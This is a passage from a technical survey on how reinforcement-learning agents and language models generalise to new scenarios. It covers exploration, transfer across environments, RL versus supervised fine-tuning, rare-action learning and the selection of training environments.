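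This state was still reachable in training, since a wrong click would have led to it. Weltevrede and colleagues proved that a policy that acts optimally in every reachable state also acts optimally in any test that starts from a reachable state. This is because no action can take the agent from a reachable state to an unreachable one, so the test contains only states where the policy already acts optimally.

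In a four-room grid, researchers varied how long agents took some of their actions at random, from the first 50,000 training steps to all 500,000. The agents earned similar returns on the training tasks, but those that explored for longer acted optimally in more of the reachable states and did better from new starting positions in familiar rooms.

The proof does not extend to unreachable states, such as those in rooms with a new arrangement of doorways. Even a policy that is optimal in all reachable states can perform arbitrarily badly there, but the agents that explored for longer still did better. Weltevrede and colleagues later used the coloured grid to suggest why. An agent that explores before heading for the centre encounters each colour in many positions, so it sees states that differ in colour but require the same move. Colour then no longer predicts the action, and the agent is more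 likely to ignore it.

The Explore-Go method starts each episode by having the agent explore for a random length of time, ignoring reward. It then trains the policy only on what follows. Agents trained this way succeeded with entirely new background colours, and it also improved generalisation on Procgen. Choosing better training scenarios is another way to widen the range of states an agent practises in.

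### Changed knowledge and changed formats

Xi and colleagues found that transfer depended on whether the new environment required different background knowledge, presented information differently or accepted different actions. TextCraft and BabyAI need little specialised knowledge, and every model trained in another environment improved on them. On ALFWorld and SearchQA, 10 of the 16 scores fell after such training.

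Skills transferred best when the new environment required the same kind of behaviour. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model tended to paste the customer's whole request into WebShop's search box, which returned many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, which probably explains much of its 18-point gain. An agent trained in ALFWorld lacked this habit when it moved to SearchQA. In one example, it kept repeating nearly identical searches and getting the same results.

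The researchers say strict action checking and sparse feedback explain the poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also classify TextCraft as having both properties. The number of commands may matter more, since ALFWorld has thirteen and TextCraft has only three. The five environments differ in too many ways for the study to separate these causes.

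The researchers attribute the BabyAI-trained model's collapse on WebShop to a difference in format. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, while WebShop doesn't, and they concluded from the BabyAI transcripts that the model had come to depend on the list. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 and lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Dependence on the list may be a real weakness, but it doesn't predict in which environment a model's score will fall.

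The types of error changed too. Xi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to classify failed attempts. Forgetting or contradicting earlier steps was involved in 4.3% of WebShop failures when the agent had trained in WebShop, and 21.9% when it had trained elsewhere. Premature confidence, in which the agent stopped checking once it thought it had the answer, accounted for over 10% of failures in every environment, including familiar ones.

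### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the main alternative to reinforcement learning for adapting a language model to a task. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared how well the two methods transfer, using an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama that accepts text and images.

They used two tasks and changed a rule in each between training and test. One was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers into an equation equal to 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was street navigation, where the model gave compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the current rule in each case. These are the percentages under the new rules:

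| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rules in all four cases, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it in all four. Chu and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed what the model saw, for example by training it on black cards and testing it on red ones.

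The navigation figures measure correct steps, so the success rate for complete routes would be lower. Choosing relative directions at random would have scored far above 1.3%, which suggests that the fine-tuned model was still answering with compass directions. It may still have known the streets, even though its answers were in the wrong format. In the card game, the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed about 85% of the time under the new rule.

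Chu and colleagues also gave the model some supervised training before applying reinforcement learning, so they did not compare reinforcement learning alone with supervised fine-tuning alone. They found that the model needed this first stage to produce answers in a stable format. During an episode, a checker evaluated each answer and the model could try again. Allowing more rounds of checking improved generalisation. An agent that has to act without a checker would not have this advantage on its first attempt.

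Later evidence suggests that the choice of training answers matters as much as the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better, but proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on another model's answers matched or exceeded reinforcement learning in some settings, including reasoning by relatively small models. Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment also supports this, since supervised training preserved old abilities best when its answers were close to what the model already produced. Xi and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether it would have transferred less well between the five environments.

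### Impossibility results

Theoretical work has examined whether a better training algorithm could always prevent these losses. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked how similar a set of environments must be for an agent to learn efficiently from some of them and perform well across the set. Learning is efficient in this sense if the number of interactions grows at most polynomially with the number of actions, the episode length and the number of features describing each state and action.

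They first considered a condition called *Weak Proximity*. For any two environments $i$ and $j$, and for every state $s$ and action $a$, the rewards and transitions must be similar:

$$|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)| \le \xi_r, \qquad \text{TV}\big(T_i(s,a),\,T_j(s,a)\big) \le \xi_{tr}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. There must also be a single policy $\pi^*$ that comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return from the starting state $s_0$ in every environment $M$:

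$$V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_M^{s_0}(\pi') - \alpha$$

Malik and colleagues proved that efficient generalisation is impossible in the worst case, even if the environments are very similar, each is easy to solve on its own, and the agent can use a simulator to try any action in any state. Having too little in common with the training environments is therefore not the only obstacle to generalisation.

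A stricter condition, *Strong Proximity*, requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. If the environments also share the same deterministic transitions, an algorithm by Malik and colleagues generalises efficiently. In the shopping example, one sequence of clicks from the home page might work in every shop, while the best way back from a wrong click varies from shop to shop. Weak Proximity allows this, so what an agent learns in one shop after leaving the shared route can be wrong in the next. Strong Proximity requires one policy to work after a wrong click too.

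These statements concern the worst case and how much training is needed. They do not imply that a typical set of games or shops is intractable, and the CoinRun agents did learn to generalise after training on enough levels.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies tests that start from states absent from training. In its main example, an agent searches an infinite grid for a goal and learns only whether each move takes it closer or further away. The agent starts within three steps of the goal in training and further out in the test. An agent that reduces its history to one of eight directions of travel can use the same rule at any distance, whereas memorising the best move for each position would be useless at new positions.

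They describe such a reduction as an *abstraction*, written $\phi$, which groups together histories that the agent treats as equivalent. Let $\pi^\phi$ be the best policy for the grouped version of the training task, and let $d_{\text{test}}$ be the distribution of starting states in the test. The policy's regret in the test then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*,d_{\text{test}})-J(\pi^\phi,d_{\text{test}}) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\big[E_\phi(d)+E_{\text{OOD}}(d)\big]$$

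Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the test, and the sum is over two distributions $d$, which give how often $\pi^*$ and $\pi^\phi$ visit each state and take each action there. $E_\phi$ measures how much the grouping distorts the real rewards and transitions. $E_{\text{OOD}}$ measures how much the grouped training task differs from the grouped test task.

Using more groups reduces the distortion, but it also makes the agent more likely to encounter a group in the test that it never visited in training. With $n$ groups and $T$ training steps, and under simplifying assumptions about how often the agent visits each group, the bound includes a term of

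$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}$$

For 1,000 training steps, this term is about 0.01 with 11 groups and 0.5 with 1,001. Memorising individual levels is an extreme case of using too many groups. Using too few is also harmful, because the agent has to treat situations that need different actions as the same.

Some tasks differ no matter how the agent groups its experience. For example, learning long division may not help an agent find a route. Mustakim and Lehnert argue that no learning algorithm can overcome the resulting error, even with unlimited training data. Their bound does not prove this by itself, since it only limits how large the loss can be. Their analysis also covers only what the agent learns from the training task, so it leaves out any skills a language model brings from pre-training.

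## How does reinforcement take hold of a correct action the agent rarely tries?

Reward can strengthen only what an agent does during training. Suppose some of the fifty training shops hide the size chart behind a small link, which the shopping agent clicks in one attempt out of a hundred. Attempts that skip the chart sometimes end with the right size by luck, so training keeps reinforcing skipping it. The click becomes more likely only when an attempt includes it and succeeds, so whether the agent checks the size chart on its first visit to the fifty-first shop may depend on how many such attempts occurred in training.

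### Groups without a signal

GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, so if all eight attempts in a group fail, or all eight succeed, none differs from the average and the agent learns nothing from the reward. Only a KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the weights. The missing signal matters little when every attempt succeeds, because the agent can already do the task. But Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the all-failed groups come from exactly the problems where a model most needs to learn something new.

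The chance that a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one success is simply pass@$N$. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, it equals

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $N = 8$, about 7.7% of groups contain a success, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted. With $q = 0.0001$ and the same $N$, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success.

### The key and the hammer

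Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues measured how many successes training needs (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026). They built a text game in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the exit from a room. Two tools, such as a key and a hammer, lie beside it. Normally the key opens the chest on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed try produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent cannot tell a jammed key from a changed lock. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the room within a step limit. The researchers tested nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool.

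If the lock changes in a fraction $v$ of games, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has changed after $k$ failures of the key:

$$\pi(k)=\frac{v}{v+(1-v)\,0.2^k}$$

With $v = 0.05$, this belief is 5% before any failure, 21% after one, 57% after two and 87% after three. With time for only one more try, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. After one failure, these probabilities are 63% for the key and 21% for the hammer. After two, they are 35% and 57%, so the best policy tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

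The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player. This player switched tools with probability $\pi(k)$, so it chose the hammer 57% of the time after two failures. The models learned to divide their probability between tools in almost the same way, giving the hammer 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

Hedging lowers reward, since a player who always switches after two failures wins 57% of those last tries, while one who switches 57% of the time wins about 47%. GRPO moved the models towards the better choice in both cases, lowering the hammer's share to 10% after one failure and raising it to 77% after two. For a rule that changed in 30% of games, switching is already the better choice after one failure, and the hammer's share there rose from 67% to 84%. Training therefore did not simply make the agent favour the key more, even though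 the key had worked in most of the rewarded games.

The models in these runs already tried the hammer fairly often. To make it rare, the researchers added training games by another player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. Depending on the mixture, the share of decisions in the training games that showed a switch to the hammer after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. Models learned to switch in 21 of 30 reinforcement-learning runs when the share was 1 in 23, but in none of 90 runs when it was 1 in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, the small probability that the models gave the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key still won often enough to earn reward.

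### Counting the groups that succeed

Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes, so a single run near the boundary between learning and not learning is poor evidence of what a training method can do.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the odds before training. They used the base model to calculate the probability $q_i$ that one attempt at problem $i$ would switch at the right time and win. If a run presents each problem $r$ times, in groups of $N$ attempts, the expected number of successful groups is

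$$D=\sum_i r\big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big]$$

They then fitted a curve to 400 runs, counting a run as having taken off if it learned to switch on more than half of the rules:

$$P(\text{take-off})=1-\exp\!\big[-\exp(-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D)\big]$$

About 35 expected successful groups give even odds. About 10 give odds of one in ten, and about 80 give nine in ten.

The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose $q = 0.01$ on every problem. A group of 4 contains a success with probability 0.039, so getting 35 successful groups takes about 890 groups, or 3,550 attempts. A group of 256 contains one with probability 0.92, so about 38 groups are enough, but they use 9,700 attempts. Large groups also did worse in the experiments. With 102,400 attempts per run and the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups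 of 256. The researchers attribute this to a second success in a group adding little, because the first already makes the group favour the hammer.

The count also explains the 90 failures. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to use the hammer, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. The models could learn to use the hammer, but they tried it too rarely to do so in the original amount of training.

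The threshold of 35 successful groups comes from this toy world and from models of at most 85 million parameters. Across twelve changes to the training recipe, the number of successful groups was always a better predictor than the number of attempts or of distinct problems, but the threshold varied. Lower learning rates, for example, required two to three times as many successful groups. The researchers also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, but could not run reinforcement learning on it because it won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly due to replies that were not valid actions. It is still unknown whether the number of successful groups is a useful predictor for a large pre-trained model.

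### A rule on which the agent never tried the hammer

In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues conclude that training had reinforced a general skill of trying the other tool after the default fails. All the rules have the same structure, so a success on any of them probably changes the same weights. That would also explain why each run learned either every rule or none, although the researchers did not look inside the models to check.

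The agent needed enough rewarded examples of the skill, but not one in every situation where the skill applies. By the same logic, a shopping agent that had often earned reward for opening size charts in some shops might open one on its first visit to another. The chest game is a favourable case, though, because its rules all had the same form and the base model had met every one of them in its original training games, including occasional switches. The situation was therefore not new to the agent, even though it had not practised using that tool on that rule during reinforcement learning.

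### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or only sharpen them?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities that its base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

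The base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely and did not produce new ones, an effect often called *sharpening*. To check whether the base model was guessing, they looked at the 25 hardest school-mathematics questions it answered correctly and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

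*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more accurate on mathematics benchmarks after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. This is probably because the model already favoured correct answers, so random rewards fell on them most often. The same training lowered OLMo 3's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

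Sharpening still helps an agent that gets one attempt, because it improves pass@1. But training may also remove rare solutions that an unfamiliar scenario might require.

Several replies dispute that a falling pass@k shows a lack of new abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training does encourage correct reasoning and that pass@k can miss this effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a reason why pass@k falls. One success in eight attempts suggests a success probability of about 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few favoured solutions. On two difficult mathematics benchmarks, training from epoch 5 to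 epoch 20 raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. This is good evidence that training can make some problems solvable even when the total falls. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, but only very rarely.

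The decline does not always occur. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), standard reinforcement learning improved results on AIME, a maths competition, at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, the base model overtook the trained model.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that the probability of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution has ten steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the chain in 0.6% of attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model completes the chain in 35% of attempts. Every step was within the base model's abilities, so this is sharpening, but the trained model regularly solves a problem that the base model almost never solved.

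The theory concerns *coverage*, which means how much probability the base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base model and $\pi^*$ the best policy once the KL penalty is included. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. For a simplified class of policies, they prove that the number of samples any algorithm needs is at least of the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$, unless the KL penalty is strong enough to make the task easier. However, an algorithm that deliberately looks for informative answers can keep the number it has to *score* much smaller. Poor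 coverage therefore makes the search expensive in computing time, but it doesn't necessarily require more feedback.

Under further assumptions, an algorithm that can return to a partial answer and explore from there depends on how likely the base model is to produce each correct token, rather than the whole correct answer. If the correct answer has 20 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of one half, the whole answer appears about once in a million samples, while the correct next token appears in about half of the samples drawn from a correct partial answer.

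In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed, where best-of-$N$ draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also show that ordinary pre-training tends to produce good coverage of whatever its data contain. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, so their theorem does not settle the dispute.

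The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may add behaviour near the edge of its competence. The chest experiments fit this view and show that, at least in that game, the edge can be located by the expected number of successful groups in a run. Training established the new habit when that number was high enough and otherwise sharpened the old one.

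### Making the rare action less rare

The simplest remedy is more practice on the same problems. In the chest game, with 400 problems and groups of 256 attempts, reinforcement took hold in 1 of 10 runs when each problem appeared once, and in all 10 when each appeared eight times. Each repeat gives the agent another group of attempts that might succeed. Repetition also helped when the number of groups was fixed, probably because practice on a problem raises the chance of success the next time it appears. On problems outside training, the chance of a winning switch rose 2.5-fold after 100 steps with repeats and fell without them. CoinRun agents that replayed a small set of levels memorised them, but the chest game has only nine rules to learn and its problems differ much less.

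For the same total amount of training, continuing a run that had not yet succeeded worked better than starting again from the base model. As Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the training into more restarts, from one to eight, the number of cases in which any run succeeded fell from 9 out of 10 to 3.

When every attempt in a group fails, partial credit can still give the model something to learn from, because failed attempts may earn different scores. Clay and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a single competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. When another language model also awarded credit for each of five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2%. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour almost absent from the base model, although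 the base model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts. When they first trained the model to avoid the answer, so that it started at 0%, partial credit raised its average reward to about 0.6, but it still never gave the correct answer in 128 attempts. They also tested the model on the same problem they had trained it on, so these results don't measure how well it solves new ones.

An agent can also learn from groups in which every attempt failed, without partial credit. Chen, Zheng and colleagues scored every failure as −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so a group of failures made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for all other answers. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their full method, which concentrates on such problems, raised pass@256 on AIME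 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%. Its pass@1 was 9.9%, compared with 10.8% for GRPO, so it offers little to an agent that has only one attempt.

Demonstrations raise $q$ directly. After supervised training on a correct solution, the model Clay and colleagues used solved its competition problem in 26.6% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with reward only for the final answer then raised this to 85.9%. Demonstrations can also supply behaviour that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. However, demonstrations require a person or another model that can already produce the correct behaviour. Supervised training can also erode other abilities, as it did in the card game and the navigation task.

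Where no full demonstration is available, training can begin closer to the goal. In the ten-step example above, an agent that starts with only the last two steps remaining succeeds 36% of the time instead of 0.6%. Once the agent completes those steps reliably, training moves the starting point back. A hint in the prompt helps similarly by supplying part of the solution. The agent will have neither aid in deployment, so training has to withdraw them gradually. Otherwise, the agent will have practised only an easier task than the one it faces.

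A curriculum matches the difficulty of problems to the agent's current abilities. Cai and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before its first success. The easiest took one attempt, the next groups took up to 8, 32 and 256, and the hardest remained unsolved after 256. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limits of what it could solve, then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems that still included enough solvable ones to produce a signal. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 rose for every model. The method combines a curriculum with demonstrations, so the averages do not show how much each contributed.

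The remaining approach is to stop training from discarding variety in the first place. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score attempts in sets instead of singly. A set of attempts that start from the same state gets the score

$$\text{score}=\bar{R}\times d$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average return of the set, scaled between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the fraction of attempts that differ from one another, or 0 if they are all alike. In the grid worlds, two attempts differ if they visit different sets of rooms. Four attempts that all differ and succeed twice score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Four successes along the same route score 1 × 0 = 0. Every attempt in a set receives the same advantage, so a failed attempt along an unusual route can become more likely because another attempt in its set succeeded. But if every attempt fails, the score is 0 however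 varied they were, so the method still depends on some successes.

Hamid and colleagues added this objective to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method with a critic. They also restarted the agent several times from states it had already visited, which is possible only where the environment can be reset. They trained the agent on 50 fixed combinations of layout and task in each environment, then moved its starting position to a different room and measured success on one attempt. REINFORCE in the table below is the basic policy gradient method with a baseline.

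| Environment | Before training | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 30.2% | 41.3% | 21.1% | 60.6% |
| Pickup | 15.2% | 22.0% | 12.5% | 33.4% |
| Synthseq | 20.0% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| Bosslevel | 23.8% | 22.5% | 26.6% | 34.3% |
| Four Rooms | 65.0% | 82.7% | 15.3% | 88.7% |

Ordinary PPO improved the agent's success from the original starting positions in all five environments, but reduced it from new positions in four of them. The polychromic version improved success from both the original and the new positions. Here, variety helped the first attempt as well as the chance of eventual success, probably because an agent that has practised several routes is more likely to know one from wherever it starts. The new positions were all in rooms that the pre-trained policy had visited in the same layouts, so the experiment did not test whether the benefit extends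 to new layouts.

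## Which training scenarios best prepare an agent for new ones?

An agent's designers choose the scenarios it trains on, and their choice affects how well it handles new ones. For the shopping agent, they could pick fifty shops at random or search for fifty that expose its weaknesses. Searching has helped in simulated mazes, but only when the search could identify mazes the agent could still learn from. In experiments with language models and robots, the kind of variety in training mattered as well as the amount.

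### Random scenarios and rare skills

*Domain randomisation* trains an agent on scenarios drawn at random from a fixed, wide range. For example, a robot simulator might pick a new friction and payload for every episode. *TRACED* (2025) describes the standard form, in which every setting in the range is equally likely. Procedural generation, used in CoinRun and Procgen, can vary a level's layout as well as numbers such as friction. The two methods are often combined, so that a program builds the levels and the agent trains on a random sample of them.

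Sampling training scenarios at random takes little compute, but it gives an agent little practice in skills that few scenarios require. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes that contain a key and a locked door. The agent needed the key in every test maze, but in most random mazes of this kind it can walk around the door. Only a small fraction have the door across the only route to the goal. If that fraction were 1 in 200, an agent would need the key in only about 50 of 10,000 training mazes, and at first it would fail most of those.

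### Searching for high regret

*Unsupervised environment design* automates the choice of scenarios. A teacher, which may be a neural network or a search procedure, proposes levels on which a student agent trains. Many methods select levels with high regret, where the student's return falls far below that of the best policy. Selecting for low returns alone would often produce impossible levels, such as a maze with no path to the goal. Regret is zero in such a maze, because even the best policy fails there, and it is also zero in a maze the student has mastered.

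If $\theta$ now stands for the settings of a level, the teacher and student play the game

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}\ \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta)$$

Suppose the teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If solving a level always gets more reward than failing one, the student can then solve every solvable level in the teacher's range. This result does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Training this way might also discourage an agent from learning a wrong goal, which would cause high regret wherever it conflicted with the right one.

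*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* shows that learning can also stall. Suppose two shops look identical, but the left button orders the right jacket in one and the wrong jacket in the other. The best policy for each shop always succeeds there, but a single policy for both can only guess, so its worst regret never falls below 0.5. A teacher that picks only the scenarios with the highest regret will keep choosing these two shops, even if the student could still improve in others where its regret is 0.3. Agents trained with the paper's alternative algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

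Prioritised level replay (PLR) searches for high-regret levels without training a teacher network. An extension called ACCEL adds small edits to the search. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. A program generates random levels. The student attempts each one, and a scoring rule estimates its regret there.
2. The algorithm stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer.
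3. In each later round, it chooses at random between testing new levels and replaying stored ones.
4. When it replays levels, it trains the student on them and updates their scores.
5. ACCEL also edits high-scoring levels at random, for example by adding or removing a block of wall. It scores the results and stores the best.

In the "robust" version, the student trains only on replayed levels, and its attempts at new or edited ones serve only to score them.

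A level's score becomes out of date as the student improves, so the algorithm also favours levels that it has not scored recently. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying each level as

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)P_S+\rho P_C$$

where $P_S$ depends on the level's score and $P_C$ on the time since its last update. Suppose three levels have values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for $P_S$, and the algorithm last scored them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. Their values for $P_C$ are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With $\rho = 0.2$, the algorithm replays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

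### How estimates of regret fail

These methods have to estimate regret because the best possible return on a level is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trains a second student and uses the difference between the two students' returns as the estimate. If both students fail on a solvable level, the estimate is zero.

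PLR and ACCEL often use a score called MaxMC, which replaces the best possible return with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the student has ever earned on the level:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate at step $t$. Suppose solving a maze earns 1. If the student has never solved a maze and the critic predicts 0.05 throughout, the score is −0.05, although the true regret is close to 1. If the student always solves another maze but the critic predicts only 0.7, the score is 0.3, although the true regret is 0. The algorithm would then replay the mastered maze and neglect the unsolved one. A common alternative, positive value loss, averages only the positive advantages in an episode, so it gives high scores to levels where the student did better than the critic expected.

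Rutherford and colleagues tested both scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots navigate using laser distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with the agent's success rate on it. Positive value loss correlated weakly with what the agent could learn, but it varied so much that it also selected levels the agent had already solved. The researchers suspect that the critic made poor estimates because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

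They also tried a more direct measure, called *learnability*. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. It equals the variance of a pass-or-fail score, so it is highest for the problems where a small GRPO group is most likely to contain both successes and failures. By default, Sampling for Learnability tests 5,000 random levels and stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It draws half of each training batch from these and half from new random levels, and rebuilds the store every 50 updates.

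On 10,000 random, solvable levels of single-robot JaxNav, all methods, including domain randomisation, had similar average success rates. Sampling for Learnability did better on the levels where each method performed worst. With several robots, the established regret-based methods failed to beat domain randomisation, and Sampling for Learnability beat them all. But in single-robot JaxNav, choosing among levels known to be solvable by their true failure rate worked about as well as Sampling for Learnability. The weakness of the established methods therefore seems to be in their estimates of regret rather than in regret itself.

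Learnability failed in turn in the mazes with keys. Mead and colleagues found that it performed poorly there, as did PLR with either of the older scores. They suggest that an episode's final result gives too little information in such mazes, and they propose a score based on how the critic's estimate changes along the way. Suppose the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when the agent picks up the key, but the agent then wanders off and fails. A better policy could repeat the moves up to that point and earn about 0.8 from there, so the regret at the start is at least 0.6. Without discounting, the bound is

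$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\Big[V(s_t)+\sum_{k<t} r_k\Big]-V(s_0)$$

This holds if the environment is deterministic and the critic is exact. In practice, the critic may overrate a maze that has no solution, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. That includes solvable mazes the agent has not solved yet. Even so, the score made PLR the best of the earlier methods in the mazes with keys.

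Mead and colleagues combined this score with DEGen, a teacher network that builds each maze as the student explores it. A teacher that designs the whole maze in advance receives one score at the end, so it has trouble learning which walls or doors made the maze hard. DEGen receives a score for each part as the student reaches it. It eventually did about as well as replay methods in ordinary mazes and better in mazes with keys. When the researchers enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, every method did worse, but DEGen had a substantial lead over PLR and ACCEL because random generation produces fewer useful mazes as the grid grows. DEGen took about four times as long to train.

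It also needs an explicit rule for which parts of a level the student can see, which is hard to write for a three-dimensional game or a real robot. Learned models might remove that requirement. *TRACED* describes an existing method that generates environments with a diffusion model, steering it towards levels where the agent has high regret. Mead and colleagues suggest using a world model, which learns to predict what an agent will observe, to generate the observations directly. They did not test this, so their maze experiments do not show whether training in such generated worlds would prepare an agent for real ones.

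### Training a language model in one of four environments

Developers of language-model agents often have only a few training environments, so they have to choose between whole environments as well as between levels. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* compared four environments by training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in one at a time and testing it in the others. The four were WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated laboratory called SciWorld, and Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the agent has to push a box to a target without getting it stuck.

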